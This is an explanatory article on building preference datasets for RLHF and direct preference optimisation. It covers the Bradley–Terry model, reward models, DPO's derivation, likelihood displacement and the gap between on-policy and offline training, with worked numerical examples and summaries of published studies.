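# Generating preference data for RLHF and direct preference optimisation: sampling, judges and label noise

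## What preference data are and how training uses them

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt a judge considered better. Developers use them to tune large language models, usually after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. Training on preferences is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although some of its methods now involve no reinforcement learning and much of the feedback comes from other models. Researchers applied it to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and later to summarising text. OpenAI then extended it to everyday instructions with InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter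 InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

In its basic form, a preference record holds a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. For example, suppose a prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. One response recommends six minutes and then cold water, another recommends twelve minutes, and the judge picks the first. The record doesn't include how much better the chosen response is, or why.

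To build a dataset of such records, a developer collects prompts, samples candidates (responses that may end up in a pair) from one or more models, chooses two to pair, gets a label from a judge and trains on the result. The judge may be a person, a prompted language model, a reward model or a fixed rule. Pairing and labelling can come in either order. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine candidates at once, then extracted every pair from the ranking, which gives six pairs from four candidates and 36 from nine. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into a single dataset, their model overfitted in one pass. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together stopped the overfitting. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pair first: their pipeline collects candidates from 30 models, selects two and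 then asks the judge for a label. Pairing first is attractive because, as Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) point out in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, another generated response is usually far cheaper than another human label.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Both of the main training routes start from the same assumption about where labels come from. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every response a number r(x, y), its reward, and lets the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

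P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the six-minute answer has a reward of 1.5 and the twelve-minute answer 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 of 100 judgements will favour the six-minute answer and 27 the twelve-minute one. Equal rewards give 50 each, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 to 5. The formula has no separate terms for a labeller's slip and a labeller's different taste, so the 27 judgements include both. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward has no natural zero and comparing rewards across prompts is of little use.

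### Training through a reward model

The older route has two stages. First, developers fit a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. They adjust it to minimise the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over the dataset. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 1 in favour of the chosen response costs 0.31, while a margin of 1 in favour of the rejected one costs 1.31, so the pairs that the model orders wrongly dominate the early training.

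In the second stage the policy, meaning the language model under training seen as a probability distribution over responses, writes fresh answers to prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π is the policy and π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over responses the policy generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data,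 and an unpenalised policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model and with the reinforcement learning. Its derivation begins with a known fact about the penalised objective: the policy that maximises it exactly is the reference model reweighted by reward,

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

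where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Computing Z(x) would take a sum over every possible response, which is impractical. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for one prompt. In that difference Z(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the policy's own log-ratio where the reward used to be and train the policy directly with the reward model's loss:

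L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

The policy's implicit reward for a response is β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], and the margin is now the difference between two implicit rewards.

The coefficient β sets how far the policy must move from the reference model to reflect a given preference, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to that model. The egg answers differ in reward by 1, so under the exact solution the odds of the six-minute answer over the twelve-minute answer rise, relative to the reference model, by a factor of e^(1/β). That factor is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

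The same effect appears during training. At the first step, the policy and reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69. Each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−margin), which starts at 0.5. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 and lowers that of the rejected response by 3. With β at 0.5, the margin is 2 and the weight falls by about three quarters, to 0.12. With β at 0.1, the margin is only 0.4 and the weight falls by a fifth, to 0.40. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

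For anyone building a dataset, the main practical difference between the two routes is whether training uses responses from outside the dataset. In the reward-model route, the preference pairs train a reward model, which then scores new responses. Standard DPO samples no responses during training and learns only from the recorded ones, so the policy it converges to depends heavily on which responses the dataset contains.

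### Two recipes

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, one of the best-known public preference datasets, using 63,967 instructions from six existing datasets and a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 down to the much weaker Pythia-12B. Four randomly chosen models each answered every instruction, with a short principle such as honesty or helpfulness in the system prompt to vary their behaviour. The pool included several sizes of the same model series so that one writing style would appear at several levels of quality, and a model trained on the data could not rely on style to predict quality. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It saw all four answers in one prompt, followed a written standard for each score and had to give a rationale. GPT-4 was also in the pool, so it sometimes scored its own answers. The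 scores produced 340,025 comparison pairs. In the version that Melikidze and colleagues use as a baseline, each prompt has one pair, which sets the highest-scoring answer against a random one of the other three.

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a family of Japanese open models and built a separate preference dataset for each of their two SFT models, which have 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote four answers per prompt at temperature 1.0, which leaves its probabilities unaltered, and with a top-p of 0.95, which means that at each step it drew only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 per cent. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The team's licensing rules excluded GPT, Claude and Llama models from building its training data. The highest-scoring answer became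 the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response, but the team kept the pair only if the best score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2. Scores of 9, 8, 7 and 5 would yield a pair, but 9, 9, 8 and 8 would fail because the gap is too small, and 6, 5, 4 and 2 because the best score is too low. Safety prompts had their own 1-to-5 scale and looser thresholds. The team also dropped any pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the models from learning that longer is better. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. The team trained each model with two passes of DPO, with β at 0.5, and did no reinforcement learning afterwards.

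### How researchers measure the result

The simplest measure of a trained policy is its win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to that of a fixed baseline. A policy that is on par with the baseline scores 50 per cent. Paid labellers judged InstructGPT, and they preferred the largest model to plain GPT-3 on 85 per cent of prompts. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline and the judge, since changing either changes the number.

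AlpacaEval 2 is a standardised, automatic win rate. The policy and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 fixed instructions, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the policy's answer is better. The score is the average of these probabilities, and it is easy to inflate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model scored 22.9 per cent against its own ordinary answers when it was asked to be concise, and 64.3 per cent when it was asked to give as much detail as possible.

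Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences with three terms: which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's answer, and how hard the instruction is for the baseline. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate, which estimates what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long. This narrowed the swing to between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. The win rate of an older version of GPT-4 with short answers rose from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent, and the models that fell furthest in the rankings were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues also found that the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models this gain is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The correction removes only the effect of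 length, so the judge's other preferences, such as for lists, still affect the score.

The most direct test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out preference pairs, meaning how often it gives the chosen response the higher score on pairs it has not trained on. Random guessing gets 50 per cent. The same calculation works for a DPO-trained policy through its implicit reward. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent for the unseen labellers, against 72.4 per cent for those who had supplied the training labels. Disagreement between labellers limits how high these figures can go. The labellers agreed with each other only 72.6 per cent of the time, so if their judgements on a pair are independent, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match individual labels at most 84 per cent of the time.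 Cui and colleagues used the same measure to check AI labels against human ones. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone averaged 66.8 per cent across four human-labelled datasets, and adding human-labelled training data raised that to 71.0 per cent.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on answers that its makers consider right or wrong, rather than on raw preferences. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction-following, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. In every domain except ties, a reward model is given one correct and three incorrect responses and scores a point if it ranks the correct one first, so guessing gets 25 per cent. Questions in the ties domain have many valid answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model should rank every valid answer above every invalid one without strongly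 favouring some valid answers over others. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, for instance in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of prompted language models as judges. Melikidze and colleagues report results on it and AlpacaEval 2 for every dataset they build.

A reward model's score on the benchmark predicts its results much better in best-of-N sampling than in PPO training. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and results in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several answers (here 16) and the reward model picks one. With PPO, reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and high-scoring reward models built on a different base model from the policy's often failed to improve the policy.

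RewardBench 2 also relies partly on judges to decide which responses are correct. For factuality, two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate. For safety, GPT-4o labelled responses using a rubric, and people then checked the labels. Only precise instruction-following used code to decide whether a response obeyed its constraint, and even there people checked that the constraint had not spoiled the answer.

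One precaution is to evaluate with a different judge from the one that labelled the training data. The LLM-jp team used GPT-5.4 to score conversations and also ran benchmarks with known answers. On the English version of MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, GPT-5.4 gave the larger LLM-jp-4 model 7.86 out of 10 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 7.85. On the English benchmarks with known answers, the LLM-jp model scored lower, at 0.650 against 0.704. The tests cover different tasks, so the discrepancy does not prove that the judge erred, but the MT-Bench scores alone would suggest that the two models are equally good.

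## How the dataset determines what the model learns

The link between a dataset and the policy that DPO learns from it is clearest in a simplified case, which Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out exactly. For a given prompt, every chosen response comes from one distribution, p⁺, and every rejected response from another, p⁻. The two draws are independent, so knowing one response in a pair gives no clue to the other. The policy with the lowest DPO loss is then

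π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · [p⁺(y|x) / p⁻(y|x)]^(1/β)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Relative to the reference model, the policy favours responses that are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, and a smaller β makes the effect stronger.

### Where the formula comes from

Pan and colleagues prove the result with calculus, but counting records leads to it as well. Take any two responses, a and b. Records with a chosen and b rejected occur at a rate of p⁺(a)p⁻(b), and records with the labels reversed occur at a rate of p⁺(b)p⁻(a). The loss on these records is lowest when σ(margin) equals the share of them in which a is the chosen response. The best margin is therefore the logarithm of the odds:

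log [p⁺(a)p⁻(b) / (p⁺(b)p⁻(a))] = log [p⁺(a)/p⁻(a)] − log [p⁺(b)/p⁻(b)]

The right-hand side is a value for response a minus a value for response b. If every response has an implicit reward of log [p⁺/p⁻], every pair therefore has its best margin at the same time. Setting β log [π/π₀] equal to this reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, and solving for π, gives the formula. The derivation does not use the Bradley–Terry model.

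Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, ranked from best to worst, and the reference model writes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The developer draws two responses from the reference model and keeps the better one as the chosen response. The chosen response is A if at least one draw is A, which has probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. It is C only if both draws are C, which has probability 0.6² = 0.36, and it is B with the remaining probability of 0.45. The rejected response is a third, independent draw from the reference model.

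| Response | Reference and rejected | Chosen | Ratio | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.17 | below 0.001 |

With β at 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the squared ratios are 3.61, 2.25 and 0.36. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.361, 0.675 and 0.216, and dividing by their total of 1.252 gives the probabilities in the table.

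Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and their controlled experiments mostly support this, but the limit is not strict. When the rejected responses come from the reference model, the policy reproduces the chosen distribution at β = 1. At β = 0.1, a common setting, it writes A 78 per cent of the time, although A makes up only 19 per cent of the chosen responses.

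Training amplifies faults in the data in the same way. Suppose 30 per cent of the chosen responses open with a compliment to the user, compared with 10 per cent of the rejected responses and 10 per cent of the reference model's responses. If the responses don't differ in any other way, the optimal policy does so 30 per cent of the time at β = 1, 62 per cent at β = 0.5 and almost always at β = 0.1.

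### When the formula applies

Real datasets usually break the independence assumption, because most methods take both responses from one set of candidates. If the rejected response in the example were the worse of the same two draws, A would beat B in every record that contains both. The odds of A beating B would be infinite, and the loss would keep falling as the policy moved all its probability to A. The final policy would then depend on when the developer stopped training.

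The formula and the standard account of DPO are both right, despite appearing to conflict, because they apply to different datasets. In the standard account, the optimum depends on rewards and not on how often each response appears. This holds if a developer draws two responses and a judge labels them as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, because the odds of a over b are then e^(r(a) − r(b)) however often the pair comes up. The sampling frequencies cancel, and the optimum is the reward-weighted policy from the derivation of DPO. If the developer instead takes all chosen responses from a strong model and all rejected ones from a weak model, nobody has compared the individual responses, and the odds reflect only how likely each model is to write each response.

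Pan and colleagues also analyse a setup in which the chosen responses stay fixed, as human-written answers would, while new rejected responses are continually sampled from the current policy. DPO then comes close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. As long as the margins are small, every pair has a weight near one half. The pushes away from the rejected responses then average out to zero, because those responses are sampled from the policy itself and its probabilities must add up to one. This leaves the push towards the chosen responses and a weak KL penalty. With UltraFeedback prompts, the two methods had similar length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, with 37.6 per cent for DPO and 35.8 per cent for fine-tuning.

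### How sampling shapes each update

An optimum is only where training would end with unlimited data and time. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, study the individual steps on the way there. They assume Bradley–Terry labels and find that one step of gradient descent changes a response's implicit reward roughly in proportion to

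frequency in the data × (actual win probability − predicted win probability)

A response's actual win probability is the chance that the judge prefers it to whatever the dataset pairs it with. Its predicted win probability is the chance implied by the policy's current implicit rewards. Training raises the response's implicit reward if the predicted probability is below the actual one and lowers it if the predicted probability is above.

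Suppose, in the example of A, B and C, that the developer pairs two independent draws from the reference model and the judge always picks the better one. Counting a pair of identical responses as half a win, A wins with probability 0.95, B with 0.75 and C with 0.30. All the implicit rewards start at zero, so every predicted probability is 0.5. The updates are then proportional to 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.045 for A, 0.075 for B and −0.12 for C. B's update is larger than A's, although A is better, because B appears three times as often. If another sampler produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, A's update rises to 0.105 and B's drops to 0.015, since B is now paired with A more often.

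The sampling distribution affects how fast training approaches the optimum, even where it leaves the optimum itself unchanged. Kim and colleagues measure this in a toy model in which a response is a single number, the reward falls with the squared distance from a target, and the policy is a bell curve that may be centred in the wrong place. They compare pairs of ordinary draws with pairs in which one response is the best of K draws. The important quantity is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the policy's parameters move away from their best values, because a sharper curve makes those values easier to find.

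If the bell curve is centred three standard deviations from the target, and K is large enough for the best draw to land near the target, the curvature is about five times as high as with ordinary pairs. If the bell curve is centred on the target, the curvature is at least a quarter lower than with ordinary pairs, because the best draw and the ordinary one are close together. On this analysis, selecting the best of many draws helps most early in training, or with a weak policy.

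Their test on a real model gave smaller effects. They trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, by DPO on UltraFeedback. In a second version, they replaced the chosen responses with the best of several samples from the starting model, as scored by a reward model. The second policy beat the first on 52.7 per cent of prompts. After another round of training, with new samples from the second policy, the resulting policy beat the first on 58.6 per cent. Better sampling may not account for the whole gain, because the first comparison changes the source of the chosen responses as well as their quality, and the last policy also had an extra round of training.

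### Responses missing from the data

Kim and colleagues' rule implies that a response with a frequency of zero gets no update. Pan and colleagues prove the same thing: if a good response never appears in the data, a step of DPO leaves its probability unchanged. For example, if the policy is a table with a separate adjustable entry for each response, the loss contains only the entries of recorded responses, so gradient descent doesn't change the others.

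This is true of the entries but not of the probabilities, which must add up to one. Suppose the only record for the prompt ranks A above C, and training multiplies A's weight by e (about 2.72) and divides C's by the same factor. The weights of A, B and C are now 0.27, 0.30 and 0.22, which rescale to probabilities of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28. B's probability has risen from 0.30 to 0.38 even though B doesn't appear in any record. If there were several unseen responses, the probabilities of all of them would grow by the same factor, whether the responses were good or bad.

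A neural network uses the same parameters to produce every response, so an update for one response also changes the probability of others that the network represents in a similar way. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, the chosen response and a response with a similar meaning both became more likely, while unrelated responses barely changed in probability.

Generalisation of this kind can help the policy find responses that are not in the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, simplified here. Three responses differ only in clarity, with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The policy writes a response of clarity c with probability proportional to e^(wc), and its only parameter, w, starts at 0, so all three are equally likely. The dataset compares only the two less clear responses, and the judge chooses the one that scores 0.5. DPO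 therefore raises w. At w = 2 the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The clearest response is now twice as likely as it was at the start, although it is not in the dataset, and the chosen response is less likely.

Song and colleagues got the same result in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 numerical features. The preference pairs covered only 50 of the responses and left out the best one, yet DPO and online reinforcement learning both made that response more likely. In another simulation, they removed the shared features and gave each of 500 responses an independent reward. The pairs covered half of the responses, and DPO raised the average probability of the other half, even though the data contained no information about which of those were good. The effect of leaving out a response therefore depends on whether it has enough in common with the recorded ones.

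### Why offline DPO needs wider coverage

Song and colleagues also compare how much coverage the two training routes need. They assume the reference model wrote the dataset, and measure coverage by the largest ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) that a policy can reach on any response. A ratio of 20 means the policy writes some response 20 times as often as the reference model does, so an error in that response's reward can do 20 times as much damage. *Global coverage* requires a limit on this ratio for every possible policy, while *local coverage* requires one only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

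Offline DPO provably has no performance guarantee without global coverage, whereas online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage. A counterexample for DPO uses three responses. The reference model produces the first two with probability 0.5 each and never produces the third, so the preference data contains only the first two. Suppose the ideal policy would produce those two with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A policy with probabilities 0.63, 0.27 and 0.10 keeps the 7-to-3 ratio between them, so it has the same DPO loss as the ideal policy, but a tenth of its outputs are the third response, which no judge has seen. Its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, and the DPO loss doesn't reflect this because it is computed only from recorded responses. A real language model gives nearly every response some probability, so in practice the divergence would be large but finite.

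An online method draws samples from the current policy, so the third response appears among the samples as soon as the policy starts producing it, and the KL penalty then applies to it. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the penalty keeps the trained policy's divergence below 2R/β, so the dataset only has to cover policies within that distance. This guarantee depends on bounded scores. A reward model that gave the third response an enormous score would make the online method fail too, which is one reason developers often clip or normalise rewards.

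According to this argument, online training does better because it checks the policy's own samples, which requires no extra preference labels. To test this, Song and colleagues developed HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5 per cent as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4 per cent for DPO, and its KL divergence was 49, compared with 69. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 30.7 per cent with HyPO and 28.4 per cent with DPO. HyPO still did worse than published PPO results on the summarisation task, and Song and colleagues accept that coverage may not fully explain the gap between online and offline training.

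Fresh samples can also improve coverage if a judge labels them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calculates that with a fixed sampler the error shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of preference pairs and C measures how poorly the sampler covers the best policy, so halving the error takes four times as many pairs. An online learner can use a first batch of about C pairs to improve its policy, then sample the next batch from the improved policy, which has better coverage.

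### Likelihood displacement

DPO training often makes both the chosen and the rejected responses less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the drop in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement. It can happen because the loss depends only on the margin. Raising the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 and lowering that of the rejected one by 2 produces the same loss as lowering them by 5 and 8 respectively. In the second case, the lost probability moves to other responses. The paper calls the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

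DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even when the training data is a single prompt with one-word answers. Razin and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with a statement, and used DPO to train them to prefer one word over another. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings, such as "yes", became more likely instead.

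DPO can make an unwanted response more likely because of how the model scores words. The model represents the context as one vector and each word in its vocabulary as another, and a word's score is the dot product of the two. A DPO step moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. Suppose, in one dimension, that the word vectors measure negativity, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the step goes in the direction 1 − 2 = −1, away from negativity. The score of "Never" falls by 2, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Yes" rises by 1. The step raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more likely. When the chosen and rejected responses are alike, what they share cancels out in the subtraction, and the remaining difference can raise the score of an unwanted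 word.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To compute it, they sum the model's context vectors over the tokens of each response, which gives h⁺ for the chosen response and h⁻ for the rejected one. The score is h⁺ · h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖², and pairs with higher scores are more likely to cause displacement. They sorted UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 with low, middling and high scores. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the low-scoring groups. An earlier proposed measure, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement.

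Safety training with DPO can make a model refuse less often, even when no preference pair favours compliance over refusal. "Unintentional Unalignment" (Razin et al., 2024) tried to increase refusals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused 74.4 per cent of a set of unsafe prompts. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model preferred refusals to answers that complied. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts both responses were refusals, so a reward model broke the tie. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts was 33.4 per cent. Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. Most pairs compared two refusals, and training lowered the probability of both, which shifted probability towards harmful answers.

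*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes another proposed cause besides similar pairs, based on KL divergence. If the chosen responses are distributed like the reference model's output, their average log-probability is already as high as it can be, and any change to the policy must lower it. This assumption may be nearly true when developers have just fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses. Song and colleagues think it more realistic to assume that the reference model generated both responses in each pair, in which case the argument no longer applies.

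Another mechanism is the squeezing effect. When a training step lowers the probability of one token, every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. Over many steps, this concentrates the policy on outputs that were already likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this pattern in Pythia-410M, a small open model, where the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability while the model's most confident outputs gained it.

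A fall in the probability of chosen responses is therefore not a reliable sign of failure. In the clarity example, the policy improved despite the fall, and Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where many responses are acceptable. Displacement is riskier when few responses are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about maths and reasoning, where several teams have found that DPO lowers performance. Once displacement starts, it tends to continue. In an experiment in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63 per cent of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. A modified loss that counteracts the drop more strongly as a response's probability falls reduced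 this to 4.21 per cent.

Developers can also add a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, which directly encourages a high likelihood for the chosen responses. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, this prevented the fall in refusals. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further than the extra term did. Keeping up to 15 per cent of pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept.

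## Choosing which model writes the responses

A developer can sample candidate responses from the model to be trained (the policy), from a stronger model or from a pool of many models. The developer can also resample the policy as it changes during training. Responses from the policy are on-policy, and all others are off-policy. The distinction is a matter of degree, because each update moves the policy slightly further from the version that generated the samples.

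Off-policy data takes less work to produce because developers can reuse it. Anyone can download UltraFeedback and train any model on it, whereas the LLM-jp team had to build a separate dataset for each of its two models. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, reduce this work for models that take images as well as text. They write a checklist of grading criteria for each prompt once and reuse it for every model they train, so each model needs only new responses and scores.

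### When on-policy samples help

By early 2024, some teams had reported that fresh samples were essential, while others had reported good results with a fixed dataset or even with supervised fine-tuning alone. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested whether the need for fresh samples depends on where the best responses lie.

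They began with a toy problem in which they knew the exact reward. A response was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. One reward function peaked at responses that the reference model rarely wrote, and the other at responses it wrote often. For a fixed total number of samples, drawing small batches frequently from the latest policy worked better than drawing large batches occasionally. Using older samples did much more harm when the reference model rarely wrote the best responses.

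The team then trained language models with PPO on rewards based on response length. Each update used 64 samples, and the team varied how many the policy generated at a time, from 64 to 256. With 256, the last of the four updates used samples that were three updates old. When the reward favoured the shortest responses, which the reference model rarely generated, fresher samples led to faster training and a better final policy. When it favoured responses of average length, freshness made almost no difference. In a third version, the team truncated 95 per cent of the responses in the preference data to randomly drawn, mostly short lengths, so that the data no longer resembled the reference model's output. Fresh samples had a larger advantage in this version than when the reward favoured the shortest responses.

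Fresher samples also received higher rewards on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and two other training algorithms. In all the language-model experiments, a reward model trained on the original preference pairs scored the new samples. On-policy training therefore had no more information about preferences than offline training, so its advantage must come from how it used that information.

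DPO can also use fresh samples. Tajwar and colleagues sampled several responses per prompt from the current policy, ranked them with the reward model and paired higher-ranked responses with lower-ranked ones. On the two tasks that rewarded short responses, this on-policy DPO learned faster and produced a better final policy than offline DPO or PPO. On the average-length task, all the methods did about equally well.

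### Why offline training falls behind

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to explain the gap with experiments on four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat. They relabelled all the pairs using an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those pairs. The online method used the same pairs to train a 770-million-parameter preference model, which then labelled fresh samples from the policy. Both methods used the IPO loss, a relative of DPO's that pushes the difference in log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of rewarding ever larger differences.

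The researchers compared online and offline methods at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither gained just by moving further from it. On all four datasets, performance rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and the online method reached a higher peak. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method.

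An online run sees many more responses, so the team tested whether this broader coverage explained its advantage. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. In the original order, the same data would have reproduced the online run exactly. After shuffling, the policy did little better than with the ordinary offline dataset, except on the chat task, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, but performance fell sharply once the order became too random. On most tasks, online training did better because the policy saw each response at about the time when it was likely to write that response.

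This is consistent with Song and colleagues' account of coverage in the previous section. A shuffled dataset contains the right responses somewhere, but it doesn't check what the policy is writing at a particular moment.

Better responses did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from a finished online policy with a high win rate, then labelled the pairs with the large preference model. A policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point and remained far worse than the model that had written its data. They suspect that poor coverage is the cause, because the theory assumes that any response could appear in the dataset. A preference label only ranks the two responses in a pair, so it doesn't indicate that both are better than what the policy writes now.

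Offline training taught policies to tell chosen from rejected responses, as its loss is designed to do. Offline policies ranked 60 to 70 per cent of the original pairs correctly, while online policies stayed at around 50 per cent or below but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy was only weakly related to win rate. A developer who monitors only a DPO model's accuracy on preference pairs could therefore fail to notice that the model writes poor responses.

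The gap narrowed only slowly as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. It also persisted on most tasks when the team replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the better response of each pair. But with this fine-tuning, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so stale samples may do more harm when the loss also lowers the probability of rejected responses.

A final comparison varied how far the data was from the starting model. The team paired the starting model's responses with those of a policy after 800 steps of online training, and separately paired the 800-step policy's responses with those of one trained for 4,000 steps. The dataset that included the starting model's responses gave clearly better results, although the other dataset's responses were of higher quality. How much the two responses in a pair differed mattered less. The models were all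 small by current standards, and a model supplied all the preferences, so the gap may be larger or smaller in other settings.

### Fresh samples in repeated rounds

Fully online training generates and labels new pairs of responses at every step. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo et al., 2024) tests this with DPO and two similar losses. The current policy writes two responses, and another language model is prompted to choose between them. In human evaluations, the resulting policies beat both their offline counterparts and policies trained by ordinary RLHF. The drawback is that training has to wait for new responses and judgements at each step, which rules out human labellers in most projects.

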